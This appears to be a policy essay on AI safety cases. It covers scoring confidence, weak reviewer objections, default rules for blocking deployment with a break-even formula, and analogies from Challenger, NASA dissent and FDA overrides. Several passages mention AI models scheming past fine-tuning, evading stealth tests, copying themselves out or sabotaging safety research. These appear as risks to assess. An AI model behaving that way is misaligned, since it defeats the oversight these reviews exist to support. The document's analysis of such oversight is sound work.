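A decision-maker might prefer a single figure for how far to trust a safety case. The simplest of several methods for producing one, according to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), is to count the resolved defeaters out of all those identified. A score of 8|10 means that eight of ten are resolved. The count treats every defeater alike, and nobody has defined how much confidence should rise with each one resolved. A developer could improve its score by listing trivial doubts and answering them.

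Assurance 2.0 has a more elaborate method. Experts estimate the probability that each of the lowest-level claims is true, and a formula combines the estimates into a probability for the claims above. One formula multiplies the estimates, and another subtracts the doubt in each from 100 percent, which gives a cautious lower limit. Barrett and colleagues tried both on a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This depended on detecting the attack in one day, revising the safety case in five, and shutting the model down in one.

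They gave these three claims illustrative probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 percent, which multiply to 43 percent. Including the four side-claims lowered the product to 20 percent, and the cautious formula gave zero. For 95 percent confidence overall, each of the seven parts would need a probability of about 99.3 percent (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95), and a complete safety case has many more parts.

The arithmetic can also mislead. Each added claim brings some doubt, so a more thorough safety case tends to score lower than a sketchy one. The multiplication assumes that the parts are independent, but the monitoring and the shutdown may depend on the same staff and budget. Bloomfield and Rushby, who devised the method, put little weight on its absolute values and recommend it for comparing versions of an argument or choosing where to work next. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 practitioners,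 13 of whom viewed such figures negatively and one positively.

The same team used fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to estimate how likely individual defeaters were to hold up. The copies played experts in different fields and revised their estimates over up to five rounds. The panel's estimates were a 71 percent chance that cyber risks would outpace monitoring and a 19 percent chance that a model would scheme its way past fine-tuning. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but a panel can be consistently wrong. The team had checked the panel's accuracy on 100 public forecasting questions with known outcomes, but few objections to a safety case have known outcomes to check against.

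DeepMind's reviewers used five grades, from strong support to evidence against. They declined to publish numbers because the estimates would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tests, and weak support for the same claim about real use. These grades are more useful than a percentage to someone who has to rule, because they show that the problem is in the step from the tests to the real world.

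### Where objections go wrong

The most obvious way an objection can fail is by being vague. Gohar and colleagues found that several published defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." A developer can't answer that, and under Assurance 2.0's rules even an unexplored doubt leaves the top claim unsupported. If open objections block release, a vague one could block it indefinitely; if they don't, a decision-maker can dismiss it even when the reviewer has noticed a real problem. A procedure could let reviewers register a vague doubt, then give them a fixed time to make it specific or withdraw it.

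Objections that look specific can have the same defect. The DeepMind reviewers objected, for example, that a pass mark may be too low because the company set it arbitrarily. They are probably right, and DeepMind itself had called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". But the reviewers didn't propose another pass mark or a method of choosing one, so nobody could tell when DeepMind had dealt with the objection.

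Reviewers can also split or inflate objections to gain leverage. Of the 20 defeaters on the DeepMind reviewers' list, DeepMind had already identified ten, and one repeats an earlier entry at a different point in the argument. The reviewers marked these overlaps openly, so there is no sign of gaming, but the list shows how one problem can become several entries. If a procedure counted objections, or delayed release only for "critical" ones, reviewers would have a reason to multiply them or exaggerate their severity. A decision-maker can guard against this by grouping objections by cause and checking the reasons for each grade. Developers have the opposite temptation, to record minor doubts and leave out serious ones so that the safety case looks well tested. Gohar and colleagues call this "defeater hacking."

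A developer may also answer a point the reviewer didn't make. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that merely denying a reviewer's challenge to a claim puts the argument back where it started. The reply should usually dispute something specific in the reviewer's supporting case. If each reply names the part of the objection it addresses, the decision-maker can see which parts remain unanswered.

Reviewers who can't get evidence can't show that a claim is false, but they can write that the developer hasn't shown it to be true and name the document that would settle the matter. DeepMind's reviewers, working from the published paper, built their own 11-part model of the system and their own analysis of how it could cause harm. They wrote that with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing material before doing that work. They recommend that a developer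 with confidential evidence disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access. If the developer refuses, the objection should say so, so that the decision-maker knows why the reviewer couldn't assess the claim further.

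## Whether an unresolved objection should block deployment

Even a well-written objection can wait weeks for a ruling. The leading AI companies have no rule that blocks deployment in the meantime, so the model ships or stays in use. Regulators in other fields have tried several default rules, which differ mostly in who must act, and whom they must convince, before anything changes.

### Five default rules and the laws that use them

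In the United States, nobody may sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. If the agency's target date passes while its reviewers still have doubts, the drug stays off the market. Under the earlier drug law of 1938, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 and 1961, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off sale by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale, and in 1962 Congress made FDA approval a condition of selling any new drug.

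Under the federal regulations in the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, a company may start giving a drug to people 30 days after the FDA receives its plan, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". The FDA can order a hold because the trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, or because the company hasn't supplied enough information to assess the risk, so a reviewer doesn't have to show that the drug is dangerous. Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the agency first tries to settle the matter with the company. After ordering a hold, the FDA has to answer a complete reply from the company within 30 days, but the trial stays on hold if the answer is late.

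The 30-day rule doesn't apply when researchers want to test a drug on people who can't give informed consent, such as unconscious emergency patients. Those trials can't begin until the FDA authorizes them in writing. The people a catastrophic AI failure would hurt haven't consented to the risk either, which is a reason to hesitate before copying the rule for AI.

Drug trials also have a rule under which only severe objections block a trial. FDA reviewers can point out deficiencies or ask for more data at any time, but their comments are "solely advisory" unless they come with a hold order, which requires one of the listed grounds. A reviewer who thinks a small early trial could be better designed can tell the company but can't stop the trial for that reason. In the larger trials that follow, a clearly deficient design is a ground for a hold.

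Under US merger law, the government must persuade a court to stop a merger it objects to. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the federal antitrust agencies and then wait, usually for 30 days. If the agency reviewing the deal asks for more evidence, the wait lasts until 30 days after the companies have supplied it. They may then merge unless a court stops them. In July 2023 a judge refused the Federal Trade Commission's request to stop Microsoft from buying the game publisher Activision Blizzard, and the deal closed that October. The Commission still objected, and it didn't drop its in-house case until 2025.

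A temporary hold expires unless someone extends it. An FDA officer who believes that a medical device breaks the law can detain it for up to 20 days, or 30 if the agency needs longer to bring a court case. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can suspend a utility's new price for up to five months. The price then takes effect even if the commission hasn't finished its review, but the commission can later order the utility to refund customers. An AI developer could likewise put up money that it would forfeit if the objection were later upheld, though no payment would make up for a disaster.

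A hold that expires after a set time gives the developer a reason to stall, especially if it controls the evidence. Merger law and the clinical hold both address this by starting the agency's deadline only when the company has handed over what the agency asked for, so a company that stalls waits longer.

### A break-even rule

Blocking a release is worthwhile when the harm that waiting can prevent, weighted by the chance that the objection is right, exceeds the cost of the delay:

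p × a × H > D × T

Here p is the chance that the objection is right, H is the harm if it is right and the developer deploys anyway, and a is the share of that harm that waiting prevents. D is the loss from each day's delay, and T is the number of days until someone rules on the objection.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a ruling takes 30 days and each day of delay costs $10 million, for a total of $300 million. Suppose also that waiting would avert half the harm. If the harm is $1 billion, blocking is worthwhile only when the objection has more than a 60 percent chance of being right (0.6 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $300 million). If the harm is $50 billion, the threshold falls to 1.2 percent. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, so 1,000 deaths would count as roughly $13 billion, and the threshold would be a little under 5 percent.

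The time to a ruling also matters a great deal. These are the break-even chances if nothing else changes:

| Days to a ruling | Cost of waiting | Harm of $1 billion | Harm of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 million | 20% | 0.4% |
| 30 | $300 million | 60% | 1.2% |
| 90 | $900 million | Blocking never pays | 3.6% |

If the harm would be $1 billion, blocking costs more than it saves once the ruling takes more than 50 days, even if the reviewer is certainly right. Slow rulings therefore weaken the case for blocking, which gives a developer who wants to avoid blocks a reason to keep rulings slow.

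D should include everyone's losses, and the developer's lost revenue is a poor guide to them. Some customers will buy a rival's model for the month, so some of the developer's lost revenue goes to a rival. But users lose whatever the new model does better than the alternatives, which could include finding security flaws before attackers do.

The hardest number to estimate is p. The reviewer will probably put it too high and the developer too low. Few people can reliably tell a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent chance, and when the harm is $50 billion the decision may depend on the difference. The formula also treats one $50 billion disaster as no worse than fifty $1 billion accidents, which many people would dispute. The formula is therefore more useful for choosing a default rule in advance for a class of releases than for settling a particular dispute.

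### What releasing the weights changes

Waiting averts less harm if the developer can undo the deployment. Suppose the $50 billion of harm would build up evenly over the year after release. If the developer offers the model only through an interface, a ruling on day 30 that upholds the objection can still prevent the rest of the harm. Waiting then averts only the first month's share, about 8 percent, and blocking is worthwhile if the objection has more than about a 7 percent chance of being right.

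If the developer publishes the weights, a ruling on day 30 comes too late to prevent any of the harm. Waiting for the ruling prevents all of it, provided that the decision-maker rules correctly, so the break-even chance falls to 0.6 percent, about a twelfth of the figure for release through an interface. Delay probably also costs less, because the developer can sell access through an interface during the dispute. If that access gave users 70 percent of the benefit, D would fall to $3 million and the break-even chance to about 0.2 percent.

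In the interface example, the length of the dispute doesn't affect whether to block. Each day of waiting costs $10 million and averts one day's harm, so blocking makes sense whenever the expected harm per day exceeds $10 million. For a weight release, a longer dispute adds cost without averting more harm, so a quick ruling is worth paying for.

Harm rarely builds up evenly. Criminals might rush to use a new hacking tool in its first week, which makes waiting more valuable even when the model is available only through an interface. A person who has already obtained dangerous instructions keeps them after the developer shuts off access. Internal use is harder to classify. The developer can normally switch an internal model off, but if the objection is that the model might copy itself elsewhere or sabotage the company's safety research, the harm may be as permanent as the harm from releasing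 the weights.

### Affirmative safety and the burden of proof

Some researchers would make the developer prove its case, so the reviewer would not have to estimate p. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* and several other papers call this approach affirmative safety. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes a version in which a regulator sets limits for certain risks and the developer has to present evidence that its activities stay below them. Some of the evidence would be technical, and the rest would concern the company itself, such as its information security, safety culture and capacity to respond to emergencies.

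*Taking control* (2023) would apply the rule earlier, prohibiting development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer has affirmative evidence of safety. It criticizes company policies built on tests for dangerous capabilities because they allow scaling to continue by default until a danger appears, which puts the burden of proof on whoever is worried. Its model is the US nuclear regulator, which limits the increase in cancer risk for people living near a reactor to 0.1 percent and requires the builder to show that the reactor meets that limit.

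The best argument for this arrangement is that the developer is likely to hold the information about the risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this argument from international law. In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen its case about French nuclear tests. The court refused, and Judge Weeramantry dissented. He argued that when damage may be irreversible, the burden of proof should shift to the party threatening it, because that party is likely to hold the information about it. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming safety case had no hazard analysis to examine, so they could hardly have shown flaws in one.

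The main objection is that nobody can yet meet the burden. *Taking control* concedes that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) suggested that companies commit not to scale up or deploy a system until a safety case shows it to be safe. But Pistillo also discussed another researcher's estimate that developers have less than a 20 percent chance of producing high-assurance safety cases. That researcher thought developers unlikely to pause if they failed, so they might break the commitment. Pistillo therefore proposed that companies first commit to writing safety cases and updating their policies in response, and only later to making deployment depend on them.

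*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) is stricter. It concerns a single, centrally run project to build AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and recommends that technical teams make a robust safety case to the project's board before passing each of a list of thresholds. It acknowledges that watertight safety cases for very advanced models may be impossible before training, but still recommends that the project keep strictly to the standard. The project might then have to stop, possibly for a long time.

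Part of this dispute comes from confusing who carries the burden of proof with how much proof is required, which courts treat as separate questions. The claimant in an ordinary civil suit has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, while the prosecution in a criminal trial has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A developer could likewise carry the burden under a modest standard or a severe one. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very low catastrophic risk, which suggests that some current models could meet a modest standard. Few could meet one that required the developer to remove every doubt. Combined with Assurance 2.0's rule about open defeaters, such a standard would let any reviewer stop any release.

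California legislators moved from a strict proposal toward a more modest one within a year. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes an early 2024 bill that called for developers to make a "positive safety determination" ruling out hazardous capabilities. The later text called for them to assess the danger and take "reasonable care", but the governor still vetoed it.

### The night before Challenger

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site would fall below freezing overnight. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the boosters, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. The forecast for launch time was 26 degrees Fahrenheit. On a conference call with NASA that evening, the engineers recommended against launching below 53 degrees, the coldest the O-rings had been on any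 earlier flight.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony from people on both ends of the call. During the call, Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, couldn't quantify his concern when asked. Someone pointed out that hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75 degrees, which seemed to count against temperature as the cause. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse. George Hardy, a NASA engineering manager, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against it.

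Hardy's remark meant that, in practice, Thiokol's objection blocked the launch unless the company withdrew it. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior executive in the room, then asked Bob Lund, the vice president of engineering, "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat." Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

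Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to convince NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening he instead tried to find a way to prove that the motor wouldn't work, and he couldn't. Boisjoly recalled a colleague saying that the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it wasn't safe to launch. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that such proof was impossible, because five of the seals held that morning.

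Under the break-even rule, the case for waiting was very strong, because a launch can't be undone and waiting for warmer weather would have done little harm compared with a failed launch. NASA had already put off the launch earlier that day because of crosswinds. The seals had also been under a formal launch restriction since July 1985, but the NASA manager who imposed it had waived it for six flights in a row, and the senior officials responsible for approving the launch didn't know about the restriction.

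The reversed burden was one of several failures. Stanley Reinartz, a NASA manager, decided not to take the dispute to the next level, and the Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. The commission also found that, over a long period, NASA and Thiokol managers first failed to recognize the faulty joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. An AI company that has released a series of models without a disaster may be tempted to treat known problems the same way, since each uneventful release looks like evidence that the objections to it were wrong.

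### NASA's route for formal dissent

NASA has a procedure for taking a disagreement with a decision to people senior to those who made it. NASA called this procedure "Dissenting Opinion" until 2020, when it was renamed "Formal Dissent", according to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023). Merely preferring another option doesn't qualify. An older training guide, NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, contrasts a real dissent with remarks such as "The other alternative is better."

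NASA (2020) sets out the steps in its governance handbook, which it last amended in December 2023:

1. The person who disagrees asks for the dissent to go on record and through the process.
2. Both sides write down together the facts they agree on, along with their own positions, reasons and recommendations.
3. They present these jointly to the next level of management.
4. A dissenter who isn't satisfied can appeal to the level above that, and eventually to the head of NASA.
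5. Any manager who rejects a dissent explains why to the dissenter and to the managers above.

The second step would improve almost any dispute over a safety case, because it separates disagreement about facts from disagreement about risk before anyone has to make a decision. NASA also gives some engineering, safety and medical staff a "technical authority" to oversee programs, and funds them separately from those programs. Frontier AI reviewers who work under a developer's contract don't have that protection.

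The steps would have only partly helped Boisjoly. The handbook covers contractors only as far as their contracts provide, so an engineer at Thiokol might have had no right to use the process. It also doesn't require work to stop while a dissent goes up the chain or set a deadline for each level to answer, although a NASA center's director can ask for a faster hearing. When Thiokol's managers returned to the call, the scheduled launch was less than 11 hours away, so without a hold, a dissenter would have had to reach the head of the agency overnight.

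In 2024 NASA faced a similar decision but had more time to make it. Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the space station for a planned stay of eight to 14 days, and its propulsion system developed faults in orbit. The Space Review reported that NASA officials denied rumors of formal dissents, saying the agency hadn't yet reached a position to dissent from. NASA asked staff whether they had all the data they needed for a good decision, and most thought they needed more work. NASA treated gaps in the data as a reason to wait, whereas at Thiokol they had counted against the people who wanted to wait. The capsule came home without a crew that September, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX spacecraft the following March.

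Officials described the internal debate as fairly calm, but the investigation NASA published in February 2026 was much harsher. According to the reporter Joey Roulette, it described yelling in meetings and "unprofessional behavior". A passage quoted by Roberto (2026), who writes about decision-making, blamed leaders at NASA and Boeing for communicating a "posture of risk acceptance" that divided the team. A formal right of dissent evidently didn't prevent that. It applies only after someone has made a decision, and staff may face pressure well before then.

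### The case against blocking, with replies

If any unresolved objection blocks a release, every reviewer has a veto. Some reviewers will be wrong, and a few may be stubborn or hostile to the company. Drug regulation deals with this by giving the power to stop a trial to someone other than the reviewer who finds a fault. The director of the responsible FDA division, or someone acting on the director's behalf, orders the hold, and the director must explain it in writing within 30 days. The company can then ask for a meeting and suggest that the agency consult outside experts. The reviewer's objection still carries weight, but someone else is responsible for the consequences of acting on it. The danger is that this person will listen more to the company than to the reviewer.

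Reviewers are also scarce. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took months and covered one kind of risk in one model. If companies needed a review like that before every release, a queue would form, and some would look for faster, less thorough reviewers. More funding can shorten the wait. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers in exchange for target dates, and review times fell by about half within a decade. The target dates may have reduced safety, though. A 2008 study by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before the deadline went on to have more safety problems than others, but FDA staff disputed the analysis.

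A third worry is that rivals may release an equally dangerous model in the meantime. This lowers a in the formula, since blocking one of two similar models averts little harm. The worry is justified if the rival's model is already available. But if the blocked model is the first with some dangerous ability, waiting lets defenders prepare in whatever time remains before the others catch up. Companies have an interest in believing that a rival is about to catch up, which is a good reason for a second vote like the one Anthropic requires in such cases.

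Medicine offers the most evidence on the harms of delay. Fewer new drugs reached American patients after the 1962 law, and in 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the law had more than halved their number without improving quality enough to justify the loss. The same year, the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many useful drugs had reached British patients well before Americans, a gap that became known as the "drug lag". Defenders of the law replied that it had kept out drugs that didn't work, as Congress intended, and that the number of new drugs had also fallen in other countries. Both sides were probably partly right, and it is still uncertain how much of the decline the law caused.

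Drug regulators have an incentive to delay approval, because an official who approves a harmful drug will hear from the victims, while the patients a delayed drug would have saved usually don't find out. Someone who rules on objections to AI models would have the same incentive to block deployment. A developer's executives have the opposite incentive, because they collect the revenue and bear only part of the harm. That is another reason to set the default rule and the deadlines before a dispute starts.

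Drug law limits the downsides of caution by applying stricter rules as more people are exposed to a drug. A company need only wait 30 days before starting a first trial, which typically involves 20 to 80 people. Later trials may involve several thousand, and sale to the public requires approval. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* predicts that affirmative safety will encourage similar phasing of AI releases. A developer could open an interface to a limited group after a short waiting period. Only a severe and specific objection could cause a hold during that period, and the hold would lapse unless the decision-maker extended it. Publishing the weights would require approval, and the developer would bear the burden of proof. By then reviewers would have evidence from limited use, which could settle some objections that nobody could have settled beforehand.

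A waiting period before release works better for objections about misuse by customers than for objections about the model's own behavior. A model that might sabotage its developer could do so before any customer uses it, so the waiting period for that objection would have to come before internal use.

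## When agency leaders overrule their scientists: the US Food and Drug Administration

At the FDA, a named official with access to every review on file settles disputes over a product and can overrule the reviewers. Officials have done so several times since 2016. The agency publishes many of its reviews, so outsiders can see what the scientists objected to, how the official answered and what happened to the product.

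### Who reviews and who signs

The FDA has separate centers for drugs and for biologics, a category that includes vaccines and gene therapies. In the drug center, a new application goes to a division that specializes in the disease. In separate written reviews, doctors assess the clinical results, statisticians the analysis, and pharmacologists the dose. A team leader combines the reviews, and the division makes a recommendation. For a new type of drug, the director of the office above the division normally signs the decision. The center director and the commissioner, who runs the agency, seldom take part.

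The best-documented reversal of that chain concerned eteplirsen, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Ellis Unger, the office director who would ordinarily have signed the decision, described the staff's position that summer in *Agency Scientific Dispute* (2016).

| Layer | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline reviewers | Clinical, statistical and pharmacology staff | Refuse |
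| Team leader | Ronald Farkas | Refuse |
| Division | Neurology Products | Refuse |
| Office that normally signs | Ellis Unger | Refuse |
| Office of New Drugs | John Jenkins | Refuse |
| Drug center | Janet Woodcock | Approve |
| Commissioner | Robert Califf | Left the decision to Woodcock |

### How staff can appeal

FDA's *Equal Voice* (2010) contains the drug center's current rules, last revised in August 2025. Under these rules, staff should aim for "alignment", meaning that everyone agrees to support a decision even if some would have decided differently. An official who rejects a discipline's view must explain why, early enough for the staff to contest the rejection. If the disagreement remains, any employee can write a dispute statement and send it to the manager one level above the decision-maker, then level by level up to the center director.

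The statement can't contain anything the original decision-maker hasn't seen. The center treats even a new analysis of old data as new information, which goes back to that official first. Whoever rules on the appeal should also sign the final decision, so a director who wanted to refuse a drug doesn't have to sign its approval.

In urgent cases an employee can go straight to the center director, who appoints someone to lead a small panel. The employee may suggest members, one of whom joins the panel. The panel has 35 business days to report, and the director has five more to decide. Employees can't use this route if the director has already ruled.

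The commissioner is the final level of appeal, after the center director. Under the agency-wide guide, FDA (2009), a board chaired by the chief scientist checks whether the center followed its procedures, considered the relevant evidence and gave the employee a hearing. The board doesn't decide who was right about the science. The commissioner can then send the case back to the center, and should rule within 90 days.

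The regulatory decision normally goes ahead while an appeal is pending. A center director can postpone it only if the appeal points to a significant risk to public health and the delay would not harm public health. The rules of FDA's biologics center, *Resolution of Differences in Scientific Judgement in the Review Process* (2009), give each supervisor 21 days to respond and the employee a week to appeal. A dispute that went from a branch chief through the division, the office and the center director to the commissioner would take 228 days if everyone used all the time allowed (3 × 21 + 3 × 7 + 14 + 30 + 10 + 90), so a vaccine could be on sale for months before the commissioner ruled.

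Manufacturers have a separate route, in which they can ask the supervisor of whoever made an FDA decision to review it and then go up the chain of command in the same way.

### Eteplirsen, 2016

Boys with Duchenne have almost no dystrophin, a protein that cushions muscle cells. They lose physical function in childhood and adolescence and die young, usually of heart or breathing failure. Eteplirsen makes cells skip a faulty stretch of genetic instructions, so they produce a shortened form of the protein. It could suit about 13 percent of patients. Its maker, Sarepta, relied mainly on a study of 12 boys.

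The documents in FDA's *Summary Review* (2016) show how the evidence for the drug weakened. A 2013 article reported large increases in dystrophin, but Unger and Woodcock both later judged its findings unreliable. After about three and a half years of treatment, the boys averaged 0.93 percent of the normal amount of dystrophin. Only three had usable samples from before treatment, so nobody could tell how much of that dystrophin the drug had added.

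Sarepta was seeking accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a stand-in measure such as a protein level. The effect must be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, and the company must confirm the benefit in a later trial. No regulation defines "reasonably likely".

In April 2016 an FDA advisory committee, made up of outsiders, voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval. Three of the six votes in favor came from the consumer and patient representatives. Woodcock then asked Sarepta for dystrophin measurements from another study. She wrote that she expected to approve the drug within four business days if the measurements showed a meaningful increase. The average increase among 12 boys was between 0.22 and 0.32 percent of the normal level, and only one boy gained more than 1 percent.

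By then both sides accepted that the drug raised dystrophin and that the newer study was sound. They disagreed about whether such a small rise was likely to help anyone. Unger argued that Woodcock had offered no reliable link between a rise of three parts per thousand and a benefit to patients. He thought patients would need a level of at least 10 percent, according to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval After Eteplirsen*. He also thought the dose was probably too low, and that it was wrong to sell an inadequate dose to people with a fatal disease when a higher one might work.

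Woodcock's written decision of July 14 answered the point about 10 percent. She wrote that older laboratory methods measured low levels of dystrophin poorly, and that some patients below 10 percent had milder disease. She also found that, among the boys who could still walk, those with more dystrophin declined more slowly, although there were only a handful of them. She acknowledged that she was using the greatest flexibility the law allowed, and justified it on the grounds that there were no other treatments and the disease kills children.

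The appeal board found, and Unger conceded, that he had had a fair chance to argue his case, but almost everything else about the process troubled the board. Woodcock had been leaning toward approval since 2014. Before the staff had finished even their draft reviews, she told them that she intended to approve the drug, and most of them then saw no point in challenging the reasoning in her draft decision. The board feared that she had chilled scientific debate in the center. She also told the board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", because without an approval it couldn't afford to keep studying its drugs. She didn't include this among the reasons for flexibility in her written decision.

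Unger wanted someone to rule on the science, but nobody did. He and Woodcock had agreed to skip the center's expert panel because it could have added 50 business days and she had already made up her mind. The board could review only procedure, so it urged Califf to examine the science himself or convene experts to do so. The board's chair, Luciana Borio, added that, in her own opinion, the data didn't support approval.

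Califf deferred to Woodcock in September. Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* reports that he said he had no technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved. BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016) quotes his later explanation that he "didn't think a political appointee should be delving into individual product decisions". Both are respectable reasons for a commissioner not to decide alone, but they were also good reasons to convene the experts the board had suggested. Because he did not convene them, only Woodcock ruled on Unger's objection, which was to her own decision.

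The FDA approved eteplirsen on September 19. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the agency required Sarepta to run a new trial. Sarepta missed the 2021 deadline for the trial's final report. European regulators refused the drug in 2018. Unger had warned about the precedent the approval would set, and in 2019 his office refused golodirsen, a similar Sarepta drug, citing infections and possible kidney damage. Sarepta appealed to the head of the Office of New Drugs, who overturned the refusal within months. In November 2025, Sarepta announced that the trial meant to confirm the benefit of golodirsen and a third such drug had missed its main goal.

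### Aducanumab, 2021

Biogen developed aducanumab to clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 the company stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. With more data, one of them appeared to have worked. Patients on the high dose declined 22 percent less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit. About a third of patients on the high dose had brain swelling, usually without symptoms.

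The FDA's neurology office found the successful trial persuasive, but the agency's statisticians thought the company couldn't set aside the failed one. In November 2020 the agency asked an advisory committee whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

In spring 2021 the question went to the drug center's senior policy council. Under its current manual, FDA (2013, revised July 2026), the council's tasks include recommending whether to approve a drug. Most members opposed ordinary approval. Senior officials then turned to accelerated approval, on the ground that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to slow the disease. Patrizia Cavazzoni, the center director, backed this, and the agency approved the drug in June over the statisticians' objection. At the committee meeting, FDA officials had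 said that they weren't using amyloid as a stand-in for benefit. The committee had therefore never considered the FDA's basis for approving the drug, and three of its members resigned.

A congressional investigation reported in 2022 that the approval process was "rife with irregularities", including the FDA's unusually close collaboration with Biogen. The FDA replied that its own review had found the contacts appropriate. Medicare, which insures most older Americans, paid for the drug only within clinical trials, and few patients received it. Biogen discontinued the drug in January 2024, saying it wanted to spend the money elsewhere, and ended the trial meant to show whether it worked.

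So nobody knows whether Cavazzoni was right about aducanumab, though she may have been right about amyloid. In 2022 a large trial of lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, found that patients declined 27 percent more slowly, and the FDA gave lecanemab full approval in 2023. But the committee and the statisticians had mostly objected that Biogen hadn't shown that aducanumab worked, and a good result for a different drug doesn't show that either.

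### Elevidys, 2023 to 2025

Elevidys, also from Sarepta, is a single infusion that delivers a gene for a miniature version of dystrophin. In May 2023 an advisory committee voted 8 to 6 in favor of accelerated approval, but the review staff at the biologics center wanted to refuse it. They argued Sarepta hadn't shown that the amount of miniature protein predicted any benefit. Peter Marks, the center's director, overruled them in June. He limited the approval to children aged four and five who could walk, because boys of that age had done better than the placebo group in an earlier trial.

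A larger trial of 125 boys was due to report within months. In October it missed its main goal, improving a score for movement. Some secondary measures, such as the time boys took to stand up from the floor, favored the treatment. In June 2024 Marks gave the therapy full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who couldn't. His reviewers and two senior officials objected that when a trial misses its main goal, its secondary results can suggest a benefit but can't establish one. Marks thought the results, taken together, were convincing enough.

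In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment. The FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments in July. The company refused, then agreed a few days later. Shortly afterward the agency let it resume shipments for patients who could walk. In November the FDA removed patients who can't walk from the approved use and added its most serious type of warning. Sales were falling by July 2026 (Fidler, 2026, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*).

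The reviewers had mainly objected to the evidence of benefit, so the deaths don't prove that they had foreseen them. But liver injury was already a known risk, and a known risk is harder to justify when the benefit is doubtful. Both deaths occurred in the group to which Marks had extended the therapy.

The first override is questionable for a different reason, which is that the treatment is irreversible. Doctors can stop giving eteplirsen, which patients receive every week, but they can't take back a gene therapy, just as developers can't take back model weights they have released. If the agency had waited a few months for the larger trial, some boys would have missed a chance of treatment at an age when it might have helped most, but every family would have had better information before choosing.

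### Leaders stricter than their staff, 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025 the staff of the biologics center were ready to approve Novavax's Covid vaccine for everyone aged 12 and over. News organizations reported that Sara Brenner, a senior FDA official, stepped in to delay the decision. In May the center approved the vaccine only for people aged 65 and over and for younger people with a condition that put them at higher risk. The center's new director, Vinay Prasad, set the same limits on a new Covid vaccine from Moderna. Review staff had also supported approving that vaccine from age 12, after a trial of about 11,400 people. In memos the FDA published that summer, Prasad argued that severe Covid had become much rarer, so the benefit to healthy younger people was uncertain and might not outweigh rare harms.

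Some of this was a judgment about acceptable risk, which a center director is entitled to make. A vaccine's benefit falls as a disease becomes milder, but the reviewers knew that and had still concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks.

The agency's refusal in February 2026 to review Moderna's new flu vaccine is harder to defend. In a letter signed by Prasad, the agency objected that the company had compared the vaccine with a standard flu shot rather than the stronger one recommended for older people. Moderna replied that the FDA had earlier accepted that design, though the agency had recommended the stronger shot. The news site STAT reported that Prasad had overruled staff who were ready to begin the review. About a week later, after a meeting with the company, the agency agreed to review the vaccine.

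Leaders sometimes side with skeptical advisers too. In July 2026 an advisory committee decided Capricor hadn't shown that its cell therapy helped with Duchenne-related heart disease (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). The FDA rejected the therapy in November. Wu (2026), in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*, reported that the agency publicly accused the company of serious data integrity violations, which is unusual. Families of boys with Duchenne had also pressed for eteplirsen, so the disease alone doesn't determine the outcome.

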